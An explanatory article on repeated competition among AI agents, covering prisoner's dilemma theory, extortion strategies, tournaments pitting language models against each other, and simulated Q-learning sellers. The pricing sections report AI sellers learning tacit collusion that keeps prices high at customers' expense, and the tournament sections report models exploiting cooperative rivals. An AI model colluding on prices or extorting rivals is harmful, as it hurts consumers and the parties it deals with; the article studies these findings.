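# Competition among AI systems that meet repeatedly

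## What repeated competition is and what it means to win it

In repeated competition among AI systems, agents with separate goals face each other as rivals repeatedly, and each can react to what the others did before. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal from its instructions or training. The rivals may be sellers setting prices, negotiators, programs that share a computer system or, in simulations, states in a crisis. Researchers describe all of these with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A very small market is enough to introduce the terms.

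Suppose two shops on the same online marketplace sell the same phone charger, and each lets an AI agent set its price. Every morning, both agents choose a high or low price for the day without seeing the other's choice. If both choose high, each shop makes $300. If one chooses low and the other high, the cheaper shop gets all the customers and makes $500, while the other makes nothing. If both choose low, each makes $100.

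The two agents are the players and the day's profit is the payoff. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in any situation. In a daily game, that includes every possible history of past prices, so "always go low" and "go high until the other shop undercuts" are both strategies. A best response is whichever strategy earns a player the most, given the other player's strategy. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only its own.

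### The prisoner's dilemma

Written in hundreds of dollars, with shop A's payoff first, the market looks like this:

| | B goes high (cooperates) | B goes low (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes high (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes low (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in the field, with the payoffs that *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) made standard. They are usually written as T = 5 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Axelrod defines a prisoner's dilemma as a game in which T > R > P > S and R is more than the average of T and S. The second condition means that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other, which here would earn each of them an average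 of 2.5 a day, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

If the shops meet only once, A's agent does better by going low whatever B does. If B goes high, A earns 5 by going low instead of 3, and if B goes low, A earns 1 instead of 0. This makes defection a "dominant strategy". B's agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each earns 1, when both could have earned 3. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single game.

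In game theory, "cooperation" means cooperation between the players, and it need not benefit anyone else. In one of Axelrod's examples, a firm keeps its prices high because it expects its only major competitor to do the same, at the consumer's expense. In the phone charger example, the cooperative outcome is the one a competition authority would worry about.

### Why meeting again changes the answer

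A player who will meet the same rival again can lose future payoffs by defecting now. How much those losses matter depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can represent either impatience or the chance that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is nearly the same either way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes. A 10% chance that each round is the last corresponds to δ = 0.9.

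Take the harshest simple strategy, known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. Suppose B plays it. If A cooperates throughout, A's discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

because the series 1 + δ + δ² + … sums to 1 / (1 − δ). If A defects today, it collects T once and P on every day after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

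δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, but at δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3. Delaying the defection doesn't change which is better, since the comparison is the same on day ten as on day one. No threat can sustain cooperation in every round when δ is below 0.5, because the worst a rival can do to a player in this game is to defect forever.

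*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments and varied the chance that a match would end after each round, using 10%, 25% and 75%. With the payoffs above, the threshold implies that players who care only about their own points can sustain cooperation when the chance of stopping is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Both can foresee this in round 99, so they have no future cooperation to protect then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not play this way. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle on constant defection. Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, attributed this partly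 to human players' inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves. Later theorists found that the argument also fails if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not perfectly rational. Telling an AI agent the number of rounds therefore gives it a different problem from leaving the number open, though how much this matters in practice depends on whether the agent reasons backwards at all.

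### What theory leaves open

Grim trigger shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that players will reach it. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Each player has a payoff it can secure even when the other does its worst. In the charger market this payoff is 1, since a shop can always go low. If the players are patient enough, then for any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives both players more than this, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game delivers exactly that pair.

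The proof uses the same kind of threat as grim trigger. The players follow a pattern of moves that produces the desired average payoffs, and anyone who departs from it is punished long enough to wipe out the gain. In the two-player version, after a departure, both players switch for a set number of rounds to the moves that hold down the other's payoff, then return to the pattern.

Repetition can sustain exploitation as well as fairness. Both shops going high every day is an equilibrium for patient players, and so is a permanent price war. Now suppose both go high on odd days, while on even days A goes low and B stays high. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B's average is still more than the 1 it would get from a price war, so if A threatens one, B's best response is to accept the arrangement.

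An infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, as Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the theorem. Theory therefore rules out very little, and we can't predict from the payoffs alone whether two AI agents will fight, share or settle into an unequal truce. A given agent also may not play an equilibrium strategy, so we have to run the agents against each other to see what they do.

### Axelrod's tournaments

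Running programs against each other to see which strategy does best goes back largely to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and fourteen did. Each program played 200-move games against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and could use the full history of the game so far. Axelrod had a theoretical reason for wanting a contest instead of a proof, since no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect, but the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect, so a player who does not yet know which of them it has met cannot choose a first move that is right for both.

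The winner was tit for tat, the shortest program submitted, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last move. It averaged 504 points a game. Two programs that always cooperate get 600 each, and two that always defect get 200 each. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first, or not until the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401.

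One game from that tournament shows that a program could beat its opponent and still score badly. A program called JOSS played tit for tat, except that one time in ten it defected after the opponent had cooperated. Against tit for tat, it cooperated for five moves and then defected. Tit for tat retaliated, JOSS did the same, and the two began taking turns defecting. After JOSS made a second unprovoked defection on move 25, both programs defected on every move. JOSS won 241 to 236, a dismal score for both.

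Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. At best it ties, and otherwise it loses slightly. It came first overall because its opponents did well alongside it, while more aggressive programs won individual games but scored few points in them. Sixty-two entrants who had all seen these results tried to beat it in a second tournament, and it won again.

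Later work has weakened the case for tit for tat. Axelrod noted that a more forgiving rule, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it finished outside the top third when someone entered it in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a contest for the book's twentieth anniversary that followed the original rules closely. The entry also describes experiments in which the ranking changed when the payoff values were different or when group heats preceded the final. A tournament shows only how a strategy does against particular rivals under particular payoffs, including when the entrants are AI systems.

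Researchers still use this method, although the original winner has held up less well. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models alongside classic strategies, with the same 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. It repeated every pairing with 20 random seeds because a model's answers vary from run to run.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The JOSS example shows that the question "who won?" is too imprecise. Four things can happen when agents meet repeatedly, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. In the examples below, each line lists one player's payoffs, round by round.

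Convergence means that play settles into a pattern that no longer changes.

```
A:  5  0  5  1  1  1  1  1 ...
B:  0  5  0  1  1  1  1  1 ...
```

These two have converged on a price war. The settled pattern also need not be an equilibrium. For example, an agent that keeps cooperating with a constant defector has settled at 0 a round when it could get 1 by defecting.

Cooperation is a matter of what the players do for each other, whether or not it lasts.

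```
A:  3  3  3  3  3  3  3  3 ...
B:  3  3  3  3  3  3  3  3 ...
```

Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals hold prices above the competitive level without communicating any agreement. This becomes important when the AI agents are sellers, because their customers pay the higher prices.

A lasting advantage exists when one player keeps earning more than its rivals after they have had time to adapt.

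```
A:  3  5  3  5  3  5  3  5 ...
B:  3  0  3  0  3  0  3  0 ...
```

This is the lopsided truce from the folk theorem. If a player instead gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while its rival gets 0 and then 1, the early defector stays five points ahead in the running total permanently. But it has no lasting advantage, because the two now earn the same. In the truce, B could end A's lead at any time by always defecting, but A's advantage lasts because B would lose half a point a round by doing so. Extortion strategies, which hold the opponent's gains to a fixed fraction of one's own, rely on similar pressure.

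Domination is an even stronger condition, in which one player takes most of the payoff, or one strategy takes over most of a population, and rivals cannot recover by changing how they play. (It is unrelated to a "dominant strategy" in the earlier sense.) Here the figures are daily profits in dollars, and from the third day on B has tried every price it can.

```
A:  60  80  95  95  95  95 ...
B:  40  20   5   5   5   5 ...
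```

One player cannot take over in the plain two-player prisoner's dilemma, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round and never less than its opponent. For a takeover to happen, something has to carry over from one round to the next. Profits might buy stock that the loser can no longer afford, or successful strategies might multiply while others die out. A big win in a two-player matrix game is therefore rather weak evidence about whether one AI system could take over a market.

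### Two kinds of AI player

How long a rival needs "to adapt" depends on what sort of system it is, and the experiments use two quite different sorts.

Some players are learning algorithms that adjust by trial and error, making moves more likely if they have led to high payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very simple example, called "Pavlovian" rules. After each round, such a rule changes its probability of cooperating by a small step, whose size and direction depend on the payoff it just received. It needs to store only that probability and the last payoff. Two such rules eventually reach almost constant cooperation with each other, but the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially as the steps get smaller. A short experiment with slow learners may therefore end before their behavior has settled. Other programs learn before the contest by playing against a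 large library of known strategies.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, normally do not learn in this sense during a game, because their internal parameters do not change. Instead, the experimenter adds a record of earlier moves to the prompt each round. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, the model received that record as a series of chat messages, and the wording of the surrounding instructions heavily influenced how it played. The "player" is therefore the model together with its prompt, so the same model with a different prompt may be a different player.

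Without a record of past play against an opponent, a model has no particular rival to respond to. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared play with and without such a record over 100 rounds, labelling the moves blue and yellow so that the model would not simply recognise the game. In one condition, the prompt described a single, unchanging opponent. In the other, it said that opponents would change and left out any history with the current one. Grim trigger and tit for tat are impossible in the second condition, however long the game goes on, because the player cannot know whom it would be punishing.

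## Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the lopsided truce between the two charger shops, A keeps its advantage by threatening a price war. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a simple rule of play can force an unequal split like this on an opponent, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. ("Dominate" in their title means outscoring one opponent, which is closer to a lasting advantage than to taking over a market.) Their result gives an exact test of whether a language model extorts its rivals.

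### How one player can force an unequal split

The rules in question look only at the previous round. Four things can have happened in it, so the whole strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating in the next round:

- p₁, after both players cooperated
- p₂, after the player cooperated and the opponent defected
- p₃, after the player defected and the opponent cooperated
- p₄, after both defected

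Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). One of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). A player who uses it cooperates about 85% of the time after mutual cooperation, half the time after being exploited, 27% of the time after exploiting the opponent, and never after mutual defection.

To see what this does to the scores, let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds in a long match that end in each of the four outcomes. X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of the rounds. We can also count X's cooperation by looking at the round before each move, which gives p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. In a long match the two counts have to agree, so

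(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

Putting in X's probabilities and multiplying by 26 gives

−4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃ + 0v₄ = 0

For comparison with those coefficients, the table shows each player's gain, which is their payoff minus the 1 point they would get from mutual defection. It also shows X's gain minus three times Y's.

| Outcome | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
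| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| X cooperates, Y defects | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| X defects, Y cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column contains the same four numbers. X's gain minus three times Y's gain must therefore average zero over the match. Writing s for the average scores,

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

This argument holds however Y plays. Press and Dyson derive the same relation by a longer route in which a certain determinant is zero, so they call these strategies "zero-determinant". They also prove that Y cannot escape this relation by remembering more rounds than X does, so a language model that reads the full record of a match has no advantage here over a rule that remembers one round.

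Suppose Y always cooperates. X then cooperates in a share c of the rounds, where c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. X averages (7/11) × 3 + (4/11) × 5 = 41/11 ≈ 3.73 points a round, and Y averages (7/11) × 3 = 21/11 ≈ 1.91. The same algebra gives the scores against other opponents:

| Y's strategy | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
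| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |

Y can raise its own score only by cooperating more, and each point it gains by doing so gives X three. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that kept making small changes to its strategy whenever they improved its score, playing against an extortioner with a factor of 5 instead of 3. In every run the opponent ended up always cooperating, with X scoring 3.94 and Y 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. Raising the factor also brings X diminishing returns, because its best possible score never rises above 13/3. Y's best possible score falls towards 1, where Y has no reason to cooperate.

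Y can refuse X's terms by playing tit for tat, as the last row of the table shows. Tit for tat is a zero-determinant strategy with a factor of 1, which forces the two scores to be equal. The only scores that satisfy both players' rules are 1 point each. Y scores about 0.9 points a round less than if it cooperated fully, and X scores about 2.7 less. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if X might notice and offer better terms. If X has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, refusing achieves nothing.

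### What happens when extortioners meet

Two extortioners with a factor of 3 each demand three times the other's gain. Both demands can be met only if both gains are zero, so each player scores 1. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) applies this to populations, where a successful strategy spreads and then meets copies of itself more often.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) analyzes a related zero-determinant strategy, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent to exactly 2 points a round. It beats Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, by about 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players earn 3 each when they meet, while two zero-determinant players earn only 2. When Adami and Hintze let strategies multiply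 in proportion to their scores, Pavlov drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from every starting mix they tried.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that another kind of zero-determinant strategy, called "generous", does well in populations. An extortioner measures gains from the payoff for mutual defection. A generous player measures losses from the payoff for mutual cooperation, and takes the larger loss whenever play falls short of that payoff. In a population of 100, no other strategy has a selective advantage over a generous one as long as the generous player's loss is at most about twice its opponent's. Stewart and Plotkin proved this for weak selection, where scores have only a small effect on which strategies spread. They also simulated 1,000 populations that started with extortion, and on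 average these moved to generosity.

Extortion can still succeed in some settings. Stewart and Plotkin's result does not hold in very small populations, and *The Evolution of Extortion* reports much better prospects for extortioners when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Adami and Hintze also consider players who recognise their own kind by a tag, cooperate with each other and use a zero-determinant strategy on everyone else. These players beat constant defectors once they make up more than a fifth of the population, although Adami and Hintze expect rivals to evolve ways around the tag. Two companies' agents that deal only with each other are closer to these exceptions than to a large mixed population, so the evolutionary results offer limited reassurance about them.

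### GPT-4 and the single defection

In an early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a large set of two-player games with a fixed number of rounds, against each other and against simple human-like strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

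In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round after a single defection by the other player, a strategy known as grim trigger. This strategy protects a player from extortion, but one mistake ends cooperation for the rest of the match. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, GPT-4 failed to match a partner that alternated between the two options. Its play changed when the prompt gave it more information about the other player, or asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

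These models are now several generations old, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved. The prompt that asks for a prediction first is still in use, as a baseline in a 2026 experiment described below.

### Tournaments with an uncertain ending

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran the seven tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Most began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Each pair of players met for at most 30 rounds. After each of five phases, a strategy's number of copies grew or shrank with the square of its score relative to the average, so a strategy that scored 20% above average gained about 44% more copies before rounding.

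The stronger pair of models was Google's gemini-2.5-flash and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, both small and now old. The prompt listed the payoffs, the chance of the game ending and the moves so far, and included instructions to maximise their total score and write a short rationale before each move.

| Chance of ending | gemini-2.5-flash: cooperation rate | Final copies | gpt-4o-mini: cooperation rate | Final copies |
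|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

At 75%, patient cooperation cannot be worthwhile according to the threshold worked out earlier. Gemini switched to almost constant defection, while gpt-4o-mini cooperated even more than before and had disappeared by the third phase. Only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat, which defects on its first move, were left at the end.

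Gemini dominated but gained little from it. It grew while there were cooperators to exploit. Once they were gone, the survivors mostly defected against each other and scored about 1 point a round, compared with the 3 they would have scored through mutual cooperation.

In the tournament where matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that this chance of ending balances cooperative and exploitative play. Rounding could also explain the result. A strategy with two copies gets a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below, so moderate differences in score would leave the number of copies unchanged.

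The rationales give some idea of why the two models differed. In the 75% tournament, 146 of the 148 Gemini rationales in a coded sample mentioned how long the match might last, and Gemini defected after nearly all of them. The gpt-4o-mini rationales mentioned it in 3 out of 10 cases, and that model cooperated every time. One of these rationales mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, but still favored cooperating because it might build trust if the match went on.

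Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning is instrumental to their decisions. Their evidence is a correlation between what the rationales mention and what the models then do, which is weaker than showing that changing a rationale changes the move. They also ran each core design only once, so we don't know how much of the difference between the models would reappear in a second run.

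The ranking depends on which rivals take part, as it did in Axelrod's tournaments. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found that none did well in every setting they tried.

### How the models respond to defection

Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often each player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, so we can compare the models directly with the extortion strategy. The models' figures below come from their last tournament, in which gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and Anthropic's claude-3-haiku played against each other, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

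| Player | Both cooperated | Opponent exploited it | It exploited opponent | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 85% | 50% | 27% | 0% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| claude-3-haiku | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

Claude, Gemini and gpt-4o-mini almost always continued mutual cooperation and differed mainly in what they did after a defection. Claude forgave most often and Gemini least, but the final ranking did not follow the order of forgiveness. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and gpt-4o-mini with three.

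Gemini's figures do not fit extortion, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the model as ruthless. Its first two probabilities would match an extortion factor of only about 1.02, which is nearly tit for tat. A player with that factor would return to cooperation about 90% of the time after exploiting its opponent, but Gemini did so 16% of the time. Extortion also depends on regularly defecting after mutual cooperation, which Gemini hardly ever did. If Gemini kept to these probabilities in a long match against an unconditional cooperator, it would earn about 3.10 points a round to the cooperator's 2.86, whereas the extortioner would earn 3.73 to the cooperator's 1.91.

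### The claim that reasoning models approach equilibrium

Researchers have also studied where play must end up if the players reason well enough. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that reasoning language models will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game without any special training for it ("zero-shot").

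The theorem applies to agents that see every past move and know their own payoffs, although Kang later extends it to agents that must learn their payoffs from noisy results. It excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. The version closest to language models also assumes that each agent considers a finite list of strategies its opponent might be using, and that this list includes the true one. As the match goes on, the evidence must also rule out every strategy on the list that calls for a different response than the true one does.

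The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each agent starts with some probability on every strategy on its list and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round. Because the truth is on the list, its forecasts of future play become accurate along the path that the match actually takes. It may stay wrong about situations that never arise.
2. The agent does not weigh all its hypotheses at once. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and plays a best response to that one. Kang considers this a better description of language models than exact maximisation, because their outputs are themselves random samples.
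3. Drawing a single hypothesis costs something. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the chance that two independent draws would differ. If the agent is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives another 10%, this is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. At 99% it is about 0.02.
4. As the evidence accumulates, nearly all the probability goes to hypotheses that call for the same response as the truth, so the loss shrinks towards zero.
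5. Every agent is now responding almost optimally to an almost accurate forecast. From some round onwards, play is therefore as close as one likes to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Kang argues that an opponent's way of learning is part of its strategy, in response to the objection that each agent is trying to learn about an opponent that is also learning. If the opponent has a fixed rule for turning any history into a move, that rule stays the same even when the opponent's moves change.

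A proof that agents approach some equilibrium does not rule out a lasting advantage for one of them, because the folk theorem allows patient players equilibria with payoffs as unequal as 3.73 to 1.91. Kang's theorem also puts no limit on how many rounds the approach takes.

Kang proves a weaker result for agents that only predict the opponent's next move and respond to it, as Akata and colleagues prompt them to do. These agents approach an equilibrium of the single game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

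### Five games between copies of one model

To test the theory, Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play each other in five games. There were 20 matches per condition. Each lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after every round, and the copies could not exchange messages. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, the games were:

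- Promo, in which two firms do best by taking turns to run promotions and can punish each other with a price war
- Samaritan, in which one player decides whether to help and the other whether to work or shirk
- Lemons, in which a seller chooses high or low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy

The model played in three ways. In the first, Kang turned off its default reasoning and asked directly for a move. The second added the prompt that asks for a prediction. The third added a planning procedure. The model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and the procedure simulated a set of possible replies and chose the one with the best result.

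Kang first counted how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched either an equilibrium of the game played once or the path of a particular cooperative equilibrium. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that the direct method scored 0% in Lemons. This is an easy test, since in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success.

In the second experiment, the prompt described one cooperative equilibrium and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. Only play that followed this equilibrium's path counted as a success. The planning procedure followed it at least 99.5% of the time in all five games, and the other two methods never did. When Kang also hid the payoffs and let the players learn them from noisy results, the planning procedure scored between 73% and 79%, and the others scored 15% or less.

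The very large gap between the methods mostly shows the effect of the planning procedure, which did the long-term optimisation that the theorem requires. The prompt also specified in advance which equilibrium both sides should aim for. None of the three methods let the model reason in its usual way about its next move, so the experiment doesn't test whether an ordinary reasoning model behaves as the theorem assumes.

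Using two copies of one model also makes the assumptions much easier to satisfy. Both players have the same parameters, instructions and list of strategies, so each is likely to have the other's strategy on its list. A rival from another company might use a strategy that is on nobody's list, and then the proof no longer applies. Kang scores whether play followed an equilibrium path, not which player earned more. In the Battle of the Sexes, two copies could settle permanently on the choice that one of them prefers and still get a perfect score.

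### Has any model extorted a rival?

None of these experiments shows a language model extorting an opponent in Press and Dyson's sense. GPT-4 retaliated, claude-3-haiku forgave, and gemini-2.5-flash exploited cooperators when the match was likely to end soon. Such constant defection is close to the opposite of extortion, because an extortioner has to make cooperating more rewarding for its victim than defecting.

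The experiments were also poorly suited to finding extortion. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relation between the probabilities of cooperating. Testing for it would require long matches against several fixed opponents that differ in how cooperative they are, to see whether the model's gain stayed at the same multiple of theirs. Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches averaged about nine rounds even when the chance of ending was lowest, and their published probabilities combine results from all opponents.

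The figures below are rough estimates of how the models would fare in a long match against the extortion strategy with factor 3. They are calculated from those probabilities, not observed in an experiment. They assume that each model keeps to its measured probabilities throughout the match, but a model that reads the whole record might well depart from them.

| Victim | Extortioner's average | Victim's average |
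|---|---|---|
| claude-3-haiku | 3.02 | 1.67 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.15 | 1.38 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1.58 | 1.19 |

Against an extortioner that never changes, Claude earns the most of the three models because it is forgiving, and giving in is the best reply to such an opponent. The extortioner also earns the most against Claude, but its 3.02 points a round are barely more than the 3 or so it would get by simply cooperating. Against Gemini, extortion would earn only slightly more than half of what cooperating could.

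## Simulated sellers that set prices

The prisoner's dilemma allows only two moves, but sellers can choose among many prices. Much of the research on AI sellers uses one small simulated market. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used it to test whether simple learning programs would come to charge high prices without being told to and without communicating.

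### A market with two sellers

In each round, two sellers set their prices at the same time. Customers then buy from one of them or buy nothing. Seller 1's share of the customers follows the logit formula, which economists often use for choices between similar products:

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the two products seem to customers. When μ is close to zero, a tiny price difference moves almost everyone to the cheaper seller. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − c)q₁, where c is the cost of one unit. The baseline values are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1.

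The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit, is about 1.92. Putting these prices into the formula gives the following profits, with the most profitable undercut in the last row:

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
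| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.411 | 0.201 |

These profits form a prisoner's dilemma. Sellers playing grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor δ is above (0.411 − 0.337) / (0.411 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39. Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.95.

### How a Q-learning seller learns

The sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for every situation, or "state", and a column for every action. In this market the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices, from about 1.43 to 1.97, which gives 225 states and 3,375 cells. The cell Q(s, p) holds the agent's estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges p in state s and chooses well from then on.

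After each round, the agent updates one cell:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

- Q(s, p) is the cell for the state the agent was in and the price it charged.
- (1 − α) Q(s, p) keeps part of the old estimate. With a learning rate α of 0.15, the agent keeps 85% of it.
- π is the profit the agent has just earned.
- s′ is the new state, which consists of the two prices just charged. The agent finds the highest entry in that row, max Q(s′, p′), and discounts it by δ.

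Suppose the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.34, and the highest entry in the new row is 6.00. The new entry is then 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.00) ≈ 5.16. The rule contains no demand formula or model of the rival. The rival's behavior affects the table only through the profits and the states that follow.

An agent that always chose the price with the highest entry would never test its estimates for the other prices. The sellers therefore chose a price at random with probability e^(−βt) in round t. Calvano and colleagues used a β of 0.000004 for their detailed analysis. At that value, a seller still chooses at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

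### Where prices settled

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. Calvano and colleagues treated a session as converged when neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row, and nearly all sessions passed this test. They measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per seller after convergence, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. It came out between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration they tried, and averaged 85% in the experiment they analyzed most closely.

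An index based on prices gives lower numbers than one based on profits, because profits barely rise as prices approach the monopoly level. When two sellers both charge 1.77, their price is 66% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but they make 86% of the extra profit they would earn at the monopoly price.

In the closely analyzed experiment, the two sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two rounds. When the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns more. At prices around 1.8, one step on the price grid is worth about a tenth of a seller's profit. One of two identical algorithms can therefore gain a lasting advantage over the other, while both earn more than they would under competition.

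Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival responded by cutting its price, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this test with 1,024 pairs of sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, on average from about 1.78 almost to the competitive level. Prices returned to their old pattern in 98% of pairs, after about five rounds on average. The forced cut raised the seller's profit by 0.035 in the first round but lowered it by 0.208 afterwards, and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

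### Did the sellers learn to punish?

Calvano and colleagues interpret the short price war as a learned punishment. They count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. They reason that if prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn, firms would soon replace the programs.

Some of their evidence fits this interpretation well. When they lowered δ to 0.35, just below the threshold, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. It rose slightly again at even lower values, which they attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. In about half the sessions, each seller's play was a best response to the other's, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%.

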